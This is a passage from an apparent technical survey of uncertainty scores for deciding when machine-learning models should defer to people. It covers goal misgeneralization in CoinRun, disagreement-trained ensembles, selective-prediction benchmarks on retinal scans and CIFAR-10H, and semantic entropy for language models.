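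Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar failure in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random positions, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This happened with several random seeds, so an ensemble of such agents would probably agree on running past the coin. A Bayesian model that gave equal prior weight to "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would still weight them equally after training, because no training level distinguishes the two goals.

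More varied training data can solve the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Both solutions require the developer to notice beforehand that the position of the coin is ambiguous.

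### Training networks to disagree

If unlabelled examples of the new situation are available, developers can search for rules that fit the old data but differ on the new. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, or heads. Each head learns to predict the known labels, while training also makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs as statistically independent as possible. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than opposite answers because one head can always contradict another while using the same features.

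A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, DivDis improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by over 15% without labels for the backgrounds. In tasks where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly during training, DivDis with four labels from the new situation beat two other methods that used 128.

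Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first network learns in the ordinary way. The second also fits the labelled data, but for each unlabelled input it incurs a penalty of

−log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to disease. The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions differ. If the first network gives 90%, the penalty with natural logarithms is 1.71 when the second also gives 90%, and 0.20 when it gives 10%.

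The justification assumes that some hypothesis is correct on both the labelled data and the new inputs. The first network's error on the new inputs is then at most its largest possible disagreement there with a hypothesis that fits the labelled data. The second network is an attempt to find the hypothesis that disagrees most. Deferring whenever the two networks disagree therefore resembles the unanimity rule, but compares only two very different hypotheses instead of all those that fit the labelled data.

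Training a second network to disagree also shares a weakness of the unanimity rule, because the second network may learn a very implausible rule. Networks trained this way are not draws from a posterior, and how much they disagree depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty. Mutual information between them therefore does not estimate expected regret. Their disagreement is better suited to choosing which question to ask a person.

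*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to the game of the same name, using a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. The agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. The algorithm then produced two candidate goals: reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. In one version the agent pursued the average of the two, and in another a person chose between them after seeing an example image for each.

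| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

A single answer from a person improved the result by about 6 percentage points over averaging, and that answer applied to every later level. This is encouraging for deferral, but the test covered only one game, and its designers already knew which two goals were confounded in the training data.

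More recent work shows that adding disagreement can be counterproductive. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained language models with a penalty for similar predictions. Disagreement increased at every model size, but the individual models became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit to the combined prediction. The researchers concluded that the penalty was pointless because the extra disagreement came mainly from making the individual models worse.

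### When none of the hypotheses is true

Exact posterior weights do not help if the truth is missing from the set of hypotheses. Suppose half of the patients in some group have a disease, but a model has only two hypotheses, which put the chance at 30% and 80%. Both start with a weight of one half. Each diseased patient multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 0.8/0.3, and each healthy patient multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. After 100 patients, 50 of them diseased, the odds are

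(0.8/0.3)⁵⁰ × (0.2/0.7)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000012

The 80% hypothesis now has a weight of about one in a million, so the model predicts 30% and is wrong by 20 percentage points. Mutual information is about a millionth of a bit, the variance score is 0.0000003, and expected disagreement with a cut-off of 50% is 0.0000025.

The error can have serious consequences. Suppose leaving a diseased patient untreated has a loss of 3 and treating a healthy one has a loss of 2, so treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 40%. The model recommends no treatment, which has a true expected loss of 1.5 per patient, while treatment would have an expected loss of 1. The true regret is therefore 0.5, but the model's estimate is 0.0000025.

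Chance can change which hypothesis gets more weight. In about one in ten samples of 100 patients, at least 57 are diseased and the 80% hypothesis gets more weight instead. But in 86% of samples, one of the two hypotheses ends up with less than 1% of the weight. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a similar general result that, under certain conditions, a posterior concentrates around the best available hypothesis even if that hypothesis is false, and the posterior's variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations. Neural networks violate some of those conditions.

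Comparing the predictions with the labels easily reveals the problem. If the chance of disease were 30%, fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 100 patients would include at least 50 with the disease. A developer therefore needs to check the model against data as well as measure the disagreement between its hypotheses.

### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez and colleagues show that a similar error can occur when the network is flexible enough to represent the truth. Developers usually restrict networks during training to stop them from memorizing noise, and this can push every member of an ensemble towards the same overly smooth function. The average loss of a trained network has three parts:

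average loss = noise + bias + variance

The disagreement scores can capture how much individual training runs differ from the average prediction over many runs (variance), but not the error in that average (bias).

The network often estimates the noise too, and the bias then inflates this estimate. Suppose the labels have a noise variance of 1 and every network's prediction is too low by 3. The average squared error is 1 + 3² = 10, so the networks learn a noise variance of 10. Their variance score is zero because they all make the same error. Total uncertainty is 10, which matches the average squared error, so a trigger based on it could defer, while one based on disagreement would not. This only works with training data nearby, because the networks need those errors to estimate the larger noise.

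Jiménez and colleagues showed this with a curve that oscillated rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and was simple but much noisier on the right. A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations. On the left, its noise estimate was high and its members disagreed little, even though better training could have removed the error there.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, reaches a related conclusion about models whose average predictions are reliable at every level of disagreement. If such a model gives many scans a 21% probability of disease, then 21% of those patients have the disease, whether the hypotheses agree closely or differ widely. The amount of disagreement adds no information about the label, so it cannot show which predictions are biased. Hoarau presents this as complementary to Jiménez and colleagues' argument, since one can test from data whether a model has this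 property.

### Variation between datasets

Deep ensembles also miss part of the variance. Their members all learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects the effect of the random seed but not how much the result would change with another sample of patients. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from a known source and trained ten networks on each. A deep ensemble of ten networks showed less variation than this reference, as did the other methods they tested, including ones that resampled the training data. The researchers recommend treating such scores as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. In the linear example, however, large random starting values can make the score too high, so it is not always a lower bound.

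Paplhám and colleagues use images that many people have labelled, which avoids the need for repeated datasets. The share of people who chose each label estimates that label's true probability, so comparing it with the model's prediction can reveal bias as well as variance.

*Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators* (Jain and Bates, 2025) introduces a way to estimate mutual information using a form of the bootstrap, a standard technique for estimating how much a result would vary between samples. The method gives every training example a random weight, retrains the network and repeats this several times. It then calculates mutual information as if the resulting networks were draws from the posterior.

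The ratio of the exact mutual information to the bootstrap estimate provably tends to 1 as the dataset grows. For large datasets, both follow Toure and Stephens's approximation, which divides each label's variance by its true probability. The variance and the mutual information both shrink in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. The proof requires the true hypothesis to be in the hypothesis set, so the estimate does not solve the problem of missing hypotheses.

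In one test, Jain and Bates trained ensembles on ten separate sets of 50,000 photographs of house numbers and measured how much the ensembles' predictions varied. Resampling a single set of the same size predicted this variation well, with a correlation of 0.84. Disagreement within one ensemble predicted it less well and was often much larger than the variation itself. This fits Kirsch's result, because averaging the members of each ensemble removes much of the variation due to random seeds.

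Jain and Bates also separated the disagreement due to random seeds from the disagreement due to resampling the data on CIFAR10, using ten resampled datasets and ten seeds for each. The seeds contributed about five times as much to the bootstrap estimate as the resampling did. Jain and Bates offer this as an explanation for the success of deep ensembles, which capture the seeds' contribution. What Jiménez and colleagues found missing from deep ensembles may therefore be small on some tasks.

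However, the proof assumes that each dataset has a single best fit and that training finds it. If that were true, the random seed would make no difference. The theorem therefore does not cover the disagreement caused by the seed, which was most of the disagreement in the experiment. Jain and Bates say that one would never expect deep networks to satisfy some of the assumptions. The bootstrap may still be useful. When they used it to choose which handwritten digits to label, it performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and much better than random choice. But for a deep network, the theorem does not guarantee that a threshold in bits means the same as it would for the exact posterior.

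## How well do the scores work when models are allowed to abstain?

Diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, was an early test case for deferral by neural networks. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout and referred the scans whose predicted probability of disease had the largest standard deviation, which gives the same ranking as the variance score. The British health service recommends that screening detect at least 85% of diseased cases and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. The models exceeded both figures after referring between 0% and 20% of the scans, depending on the network and the dataset. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021), by Band and colleagues, later introduced a public benchmark of retinal scans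 and ranked them by the entropy of the predictive mixture, which reflects noise as well as disagreement.

Later experiments compared the two kinds of score directly. Total uncertainty usually does better when the test counts all errors, as most tests do. More surprisingly, it often does better even when the test counts only regret.

### Tests that count all errors

The usual test is selective prediction, in which a model rejects its most uncertain inputs and researchers measure the loss on the rest. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that the average loss over all levels of coverage is lowest when the model ranks inputs by their expected loss. The best score for this test is therefore total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss that the test uses.

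The experiment used a random forest of 20 decision trees to predict the type of forest growing on a plot of land. Each tree is a hypothesis. The table shows the error rate on the plots where the model did not abstain, averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Loss used to define the score | Total uncertainty | Noise only | Disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |
| Squared error (Brier score) | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
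| 0/1 loss | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |

Mutual information, the disagreement score for log loss, had the highest error rate of the nine scores. Its average error was about a third higher than that of total uncertainty under 0/1 loss. Even the noise estimates did better than the disagreement scores in every row.

Matching the uncertainty score to the test loss mattered less when the test used log loss. Total uncertainty gave 0.916 when defined by log loss and 0.915 when defined by the Brier score, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The choice between total uncertainty and disagreement had a larger effect, since mutual information, which measures disagreement, gave 1.047.

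Hofman and colleagues add that many researchers judge disagreement scores by rejection curves, even though scores do well on these curves by tracking something other than disagreement. A poor rejection curve for mutual information is a good reason not to use it for reducing total errors, but weak evidence about how well it measures disagreement.

### The model that makes the decision

A developer with ten networks may deploy their average, or only one of them to save computation. Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether the score should depend on this choice. Suppose one network gives a patient a 90% chance of disease and the other nine give 10%. Mutual information is 0.21 bits whichever network is deployed. The developer can detect that the deployed network is the outlier by using the average divergence from its prediction to all ten predictions, which is 2.28 bits for the outlier and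 0.25 bits for any of the other nine.

In the experiment, ensembles of ten networks classified images from four collections. The researchers measured accuracy on the retained images, averaged over coverage levels from 50% to 100%.

| Score | One network decides | The mixture decides |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.67% | 83.02% |
| Entropy of the mixture | 88.12% | 90.23% |
| Mutual information | 88.12% | 90.07% |
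| Average divergence from the deployed network | 88.23% | 89.17% |
| Entropy of the mixture plus reverse mutual information | 88.22% | 90.30% |

When the mixture made the predictions, the best score was the entropy of the mixture plus reverse mutual information (the average divergence from the mixture to the hypotheses). The best scores for a single network's predictions compared that network with the others.

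In these results, matching the score to the deployed model mattered mainly when the mixture decided. In that case, a score built around a single network lost about 1.1 percentage points. When a single network decided, the best score for the mixture lost only 0.02 points, well within the variation between runs. Letting the mixture decide instead of one network gained about two points, far more than any choice among the better scores.

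### Measuring regret with repeated labels

None of these tests can distinguish an error caused by epistemic uncertainty from one caused by noise. Paplhám and colleagues separated the two by treating the frequencies of repeated human labels as the true probabilities. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Regret under log loss is then the KL divergence from the distribution of human labels to the model's prediction.

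The researchers tested fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations. They ranked the photographs by each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty and measured the average regret on the photographs that remained at each level of coverage. They then rescaled the result so that the best possible ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. A deep ensemble scored 0.478, so it closed only about half the gap between random and optimal deferral.

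The researchers then ranked the fourteen methods by this test and by three more common ones. One of the three, out-of-distribution detection, checks whether a score is higher for images from an unfamiliar collection. The next table gives the correlation between each ranking and the ranking by regret, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DCIC is a group of datasets with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL contains faces whose ages people had guessed.

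| Test compared with regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting similar but unfamiliar images | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. On CIFAR-10H, a method's success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore almost no help in predicting how well it identifies regret. Instability in the regret ranking does not explain this, because repeating the test with other random seeds gave rankings that correlated at 0.93.

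A method can be good at detecting unfamiliar images but bad at ordering regret, because an unusual photograph of plankton may be easier to classify than an ordinary one. The ideal detector compares how common an image is in the two collections, without using the labels or the model's predictions. The method DDU scores an image by how rare its internal features were in training. It was the best detector on average across the DCIC datasets, with a 92% chance of ranking an unfamiliar image above an ordinary one. But it came fourteenth of fifteen methods at ordering regret, with an average score of 0.95, barely better than random.

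### Why selective prediction gives almost the same ranking

Selective prediction measures total risk, which includes noise, yet it agrees closely with the regret test because developers usually train classifiers on one label per input. Suppose 60% of people call a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog. A network trained this way may give "cat" 99%, in which case the noise is 0.97 bits and the regret is 1.70 bits. If everyone agrees that another photograph shows a cat, and the network again gives "cat" 99%, the noise is zero and the regret is 0.01 bits. Noise and regret are therefore both higher for the ambiguous photograph.

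If the network instead learns to predict 60% for the ambiguous photograph, the noise stays at 0.97 bits but the regret falls to zero. Paplhám and colleagues could test this because the DCIC datasets also have several labels for each training image. They trained the networks once on a single label per image and once on the full distribution of labels.

| Dataset and training labels | Regret as a share of risk | Correlation of risk and regret across images | Correlation of the two rankings of methods |
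|---|---|---|---|
| Treeversity#6, one label | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Treeversity#6, full distribution | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Pig, one label | 44% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Pig, full distribution | 34% | 0.50 | 0.81 |

On Treeversity#6, training on the full distribution made a method's rank on selective prediction a very poor predictor of its rank on regret. The regret ranking remained stable, with a correlation of 0.82 between seeds. On Pig, risk and regret also diverged across images, but the two rankings of methods still agreed fairly well. Treeversity#6 is therefore the only one of these datasets where a developer would clearly choose a different method to reduce regret than to reduce errors.

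Regret was also harder to identify on Pig. The best of fifteen methods scored 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1, and two were worse than random. Methods may succeed on CIFAR-10H partly because noise and regret occur together there, so a score can be used to identify regret by identifying ambiguous photographs.

### Total uncertainty can identify regret better than disagreement

To avoid regret, a Bayesian model should in theory choose which cases to defer by their expected regret. On CIFAR-10H, however, total uncertainty ranked the photographs by regret at least as well as the epistemic estimate did for all fourteen methods, under both log loss and 0/1 loss. The next table shows three of these methods, and lower scores are again better.

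| Source of the hypotheses | Log loss: epistemic | Log loss: total | 0/1 loss: epistemic | 0/1 loss: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (10% of neurons off) | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.868 | 0.100 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.969 | 0.103 |

The differences are small under log loss and very large under 0/1 loss. If all the sampled networks name the same animal, their estimated regret under 0/1 loss is zero, even if they are all wrong. The test puts tied photographs in random order, so a method whose networks almost always agree on the label will score close to 1. This probably explains the result for the Laplace approximation. Even when the networks agree, total uncertainty distinguishes a photograph whose label they give 55% probability from one whose label they give 99%.

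This result is consistent with Franc and Paplham's theorem, which applies to a model with the correct posterior. The measured regret also includes errors that all the networks share, which disagreement does not detect. A developer with five or ten networks therefore has a strong practical reason to try total uncertainty first, even when the aim is to defer only the cases where a better-informed person could avoid the error.

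A model can also order cases well but predict poorly. Evidential networks, in which a single network outputs a distribution over label probabilities, had the best score for ordering regret under log loss, at 0.153. But their average regret on the decided photographs was the highest of the fourteen methods, at 0.81 nats compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble, and their accuracy was 90.3% compared with the ensemble's 95.9%. The rescaling is useful for comparing scores, but a hospital would need the unscaled figures.

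### Correlated estimates of noise and disagreement

If a model's estimates of noise and disagreement always rise and fall together, reporting both adds little information. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh evaluated nineteen methods and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates on standard benchmarks. They concluded that the estimates capture the same kind of uncertainty.

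Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be correlated too. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, the true noise and the true regret had a correlation of 0.87, while the deep ensemble's estimates of them had a correlation of only 0.77, so by this standard the estimates were not too similar. A high correlation between estimates therefore does not prove that a method has failed to separate noise from regret.

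The reply does not show that the methods succeed, however. For some methods, the two estimates were correlated above 0.95, more strongly than the true quantities. The researchers checked more directly whether a weighted sum of both estimates could get closer to the best possible trade-offs between coverage, errors and regret than either estimate or their plain sum. They measured the remaining distance on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. For the median method, the weighted sum reduced this distance by only 4% on Pig, to 0.40, and by 9% on Treeversity#6, to 0.28. They chose the weights using the test images, which favours the weighted sum.

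Toure and Stephens offer another explanation for the high correlations. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and measured how the two estimates responded. When they trained the whole network as a Bayesian model on CIFAR-10, each 1% rise in estimated noise came with a change of at most 0.04% in mutual information. When they kept a pretrained network fixed and made only its last part Bayesian, the change was between 0.7% and 1.8%. Some change is legitimate, because a model learns less from noisier labels. But the large gap between the two set-ups suggests that some of the reported overlap comes from how developers build the networks rather than from the formulas for the scores.

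### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many papers recommend mutual information because it detects unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues found some support for this when they compared three disagreement scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested three collections of unfamiliar images with three sources of hypotheses, and mutual information did best in all nine comparisons. With deep ensembles and photographs of house numbers, it ranked the unfamiliar image above the familiar one 87.2% of the time, compared with 86.8% for variance and 77.6% for regret under 0/1 loss.

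That comparison left out total uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues included it and found that total uncertainty or the noise estimate was best on 15 of 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, and a disagreement score was best on the other. They suggest that the familiar images may have contained little noise, in which case high total uncertainty would by itself be a sign of something unusual. But when they gradually corrupted ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the disagreement scores were better at detecting corruption at moderate levels, but not at the highest level.

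All of the scores can also largely fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones. In the age-guessing task, Paplhám and colleagues showed the models faces of drawings, dolls and animals, for which no age is correct. The fourteen methods gave such a face a higher score than an ordinary one between 48% and 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The networks' internal features contained enough information to do better, because a simple classifier trained on them separated the two groups with a score of 98%. Part of that success came from the style of the images, since a similar classifier could also tell which of the two image sources a real face came from. Still, a developer who expects a particular kind of unfamiliar input will probably do better by training a detector for it than by relying on disagreement.

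### Retinal scans with unequal errors

The scores in these experiments treat all labels alike, but missing a severe case of retinopathy is much worse than a false alarm. Toure and Stephens tested whether disagreement about the severe grades is a better trigger for deferral than disagreement in general. They combined 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections, sorted them into four grades and counted the two most severe as critical. A Bayesian network made 30 predictions per photograph, each with a different draw of its parameters.

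Their score uses the approximation of mutual information described earlier, in which each label contributes half its variance divided by its mean probability. The score is the larger of the contributions from the two critical grades. To compare scores, they looked at the critical scans that the model did not defer and measured how many it wrongly graded as safe.

| Score | Missed share, averaged over coverage | Missed share at 80% coverage |
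|---|---|---|
| Larger contribution from a critical grade | 28.5% | 30.2% |
| Mutual information | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| Variance, all grades | 45.7% | 34.1% |
| Entropy of the mixture | 60.4% | 40.1% |
| Variance, critical grades only | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The new score reduced the average missed share by 34.7% compared with mutual information. At 80% coverage, which is closer to how a clinic might use it, the reduction was about 11%. Variance restricted to the critical grades gave the worst result in the table, so focusing on those grades was not enough by itself. Because the most severe grade had an average probability of only about 6%, its variance stayed low without the division by the mean.

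Unlike the previous tests, this one favours mutual information over total entropy, but it uses an unusual measure, the share of retained critical cases that the model misses. For entropy, this share averages 60% over all levels of coverage but is 40% at 80% coverage, so it must rise as the model defers more scans. Deferring a scan can never increase the number of missed patients, but the share can rise if the model mostly defers critical cases that it had recognised, because the critical cases it keeps will increasingly be ones that it confidently calls healthy. A clinic that cared about the number of missed patients instead could rank the scores differently.

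The new score also used information that mutual information did not, namely which grades matter. A natural alternative would use the same information to calculate the expected loss of each decision, with a larger penalty for missing a severe case, and then apply Chow's rule to defer the scans with the highest expected loss. None of the ten scores in the experiment did this. The results therefore show that a trigger should take into account the unequal harm of different errors, but not that disagreement is the best way to do it.

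The best score also depended on the source of the hypotheses. With Monte Carlo dropout, the score based on critical grades averaged 41.9% and mutual information 42.5%. Another of the researchers' scores, which rises only when the hypotheses shift probability between a safe grade and a critical one, did best at 19.7%. It was also the best with an ensemble of five networks, at 22.3%, but did much worse with the original Bayesian network, at 41.6%. A clinic would need to repeat the comparison with its own model before choosing a score.

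Mutual information also failed to separate serious errors from milder ones. It was 0.024 nats when the model graded the most severe scans as healthy and 0.027 nats when the model graded them one level too low, out of a maximum of 1.39 nats for four grades. The contributions of the individual grades differed between the two kinds of error, so a doctor who received them would learn something that the single score doesn't show.

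### Rare failures and benchmark averages

These experiments reveal little about minority hypotheses that matter only in rare cases. Suppose a scanner fault affects one patient in 10,000 and makes the model miss a deadly disease. A random test set of 10,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing no such patient. Even if it contained ten, and the model decided all ten wrongly at 80% coverage, the error rate would rise by only 0.125 percentage points. The risk–coverage curve would barely change, even if each of those errors were 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one.

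A larger test set would help with a fault that occurs independently from patient to patient, but not with one that affects all of a hospital's patients if a single hypothesis is true, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients and a minority hypothesis with a weight of 1%.

If 100 hospitals each used such a model, the minority hypothesis would be true at about one of them, and a trigger that did not account for it would make all its errors there. A cautious trigger would defer once at each hospital and make no errors. Researchers who tested both triggers at a single hospital would usually conclude that the cautious one had wasted a doctor's time. Taking the median over many hospitals would lead to the same conclusion. Only the mean would show that the other trigger had made ten errors per hospital, and only if the sample included the hospital where the minority hypothesis was true.

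The benchmarks also leave out the feedback that makes such errors accumulate, since each network gets a fixed set of test images and its decisions do not affect which labels it sees later. No one takes over the rejected images either, so the experiments measure the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, not how well the model and a doctor do together. Repeated labels do not fill this gap. They show how much annotators disagree about an image, but if all of them make the same mistake, the benchmark's reference label will be wrong.

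Experiments that make two rules indistinguishable during training, such as those with CoinRun, come closer to testing a minority hypothesis. A similar test for deferral could vary how strongly the training data favour the wrong rule, then measure both the number of errors before the first deferral and the average error rate.

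## Do the scores work for language models and learned reward models?

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and a developer can train five or ten copies of it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can word the same answer in many ways. Training a second large model is usually too expensive, so researchers normally have one network and no posterior. They need a substitute for the hypotheses a posterior would contain, and their choice of substitute determines which errors a score can detect.

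### Entropy over meanings

Suppose a model is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or any of eight other sentences that mean the same. The entropy of the texts is log 10, or 3.3 bits, although every text gives the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by measuring entropy over meanings:

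1. The model answers the same question ten times, with only the random seed changing.
2. A second language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are summed, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals.

If the probabilities are hidden, the share of answers in each group works about as well. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If six of ten answers named the right variant and four named the wrong one, the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits.

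Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the entropy of the texts and 50% for guessing. Grouping the answers by meaning sometimes fails. In one case, some answers gave the full date of a product launch and others only the year, so the score was high although the answers were compatible. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", where the first implies the second but not the reverse.

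All ten answers come from one network with the same parameters, so nothing in this procedure serves as a hypothesis. *Semantic Energy* (2025) therefore classes semantic entropy as aleatoric. One could also argue that a network trained on many people's writing learns an average of what they would say. Its output would then resemble a predictive mixture whose components nobody can inspect, and semantic entropy would be closer to total uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

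### Questions with several right answers

A trigger based on semantic entropy can treat a question with several right answers the same as one where the model is guessing. If a user asks for a member of a four-person band and the model names each member equally often, the semantic entropy is 2 bits. It is also 2 bits if the user asks for the band's drummer and the model guesses each of the four equally often. Every answer to the first question is right, but three quarters of the answers to the second are wrong.

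Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that existing scores work well on unambiguous questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. *MAQA* (2024) suggests that the kind of ambiguity matters, because scores became much worse at detecting errors when questions asked for several answers, but declined less when the wording was ambiguous and each reading had a single answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate estimate of ambiguity improved error prediction for every model, score and dataset it tested.

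### Mutual information from repeated prompting

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, try to distinguish a model's ignorance from the variety of valid answers to a question by showing the model one of its own answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to computer programs, describes the steps. The model answers a question, then answers it again with its first answer added to the prompt. The method groups the answers by meaning, records how probable each one is when each of the others is in the prompt, and calculates the mutual information between the first answer and the second.

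Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If both are right, seeing one of them should not change the probabilities for the next attempt, so the mutual information is zero. If the model is guessing, it may have a 90% chance of repeating the answer it has just seen. The mutual information is then 1 − h(0.9) = 0.53 bits, where h is the entropy of a two-way split. Semantic entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

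A second draw can provide information that is missing from a single draw, as with the fair coin and the one-sided coin. The first answer acts as evidence about a hidden hypothesis. If the model behaved like an exact Bayesian mixture, and the answers were independent given the hypothesis, the mutual information between two answers could not exceed the mutual information between the hypothesis and one answer.

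The method also comes with a bound that does not require the model to be Bayesian. Let Q be the model's joint distribution over the two answers, with Q₁ and Q₂ for each answer separately, and let P₁ and P₂ be the true distributions. The bound assumes that the true answers are independent, so that seeing one right answer has no effect on what the next should be. Then

D(Q‖P₁P₂) = I + D(Q₁‖P₁) + D(Q₂‖P₂)

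where I is the mutual information between the two answers. Divergences are never negative, so the model's joint distribution is at least I away from the truth. A high score therefore proves that the model is wrong about the distribution of answers, but a low score proves nothing. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a score of zero, because its error lies entirely in the other two terms.

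The assumption can also fail in practice. If a model treats the answer in the prompt as a request for a different one, its two answers depend on each other even when both are right. It may also repeat that answer because it tends to defer to the prompt. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reported gains over simpler scores came mainly from questions with several right answers, and that the benefit on ordinary questions was limited.

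### Answers that are consistent but wrong

Language models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Semantic Energy* reports that in some datasets, when all sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) selected questions that two models answered with at least 95% confidence. For finding the errors among them, the consistency of repeated answers scored 51%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best score, which used the entropy of the network's final layer, reached 69–73%. Abstaining on a fifth of these questions raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the score.

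Such errors limit how far deferral can reduce the error rate. Suppose 40% of a model's answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and 20% of those are wrong. Even the lowest possible threshold accepts all of these answers, so the model cannot get its error rate below 20% unless it refuses every question.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On biomedical questions, the entropy scores brought Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% only when it answered almost no questions. Phillips and colleagues added a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. Training the probe requires questions with known answers.

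The next table shows results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each number is the area between a score's risk–coverage curve and the best possible curve, so lower is better.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.138 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.073 |

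The probe halved the area for Qwen, which gave many wrong answers with zero entropy, but made the curve slightly worse for Llama and Ministral. Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved the curve in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and worsened it in five. When Phillips and colleagues set thresholds to reach target error rates between 5% and 30%, semantic entropy alone came closer to the targets in seven of the twelve cases. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The results support the title's claim for some models but do not show that the probe is generally worth adding to semantic entropy. The probe helped more consistently when added to the average log-probability of the words in a single answer, a score that takes less computation.

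A developer can at least choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold on questions with known answers, calculates an upper confidence bound and chooses the highest threshold whose bound meets the target. This works with any score, provided that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold, but it does not improve the score. If the error rate is at least 20% at every threshold and the target is 5%, no threshold qualifies and the model has to abstain on everything.

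Another option is to train the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of such training came largely from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. An ICML position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), argues that most current scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct.

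### Other models as hypotheses

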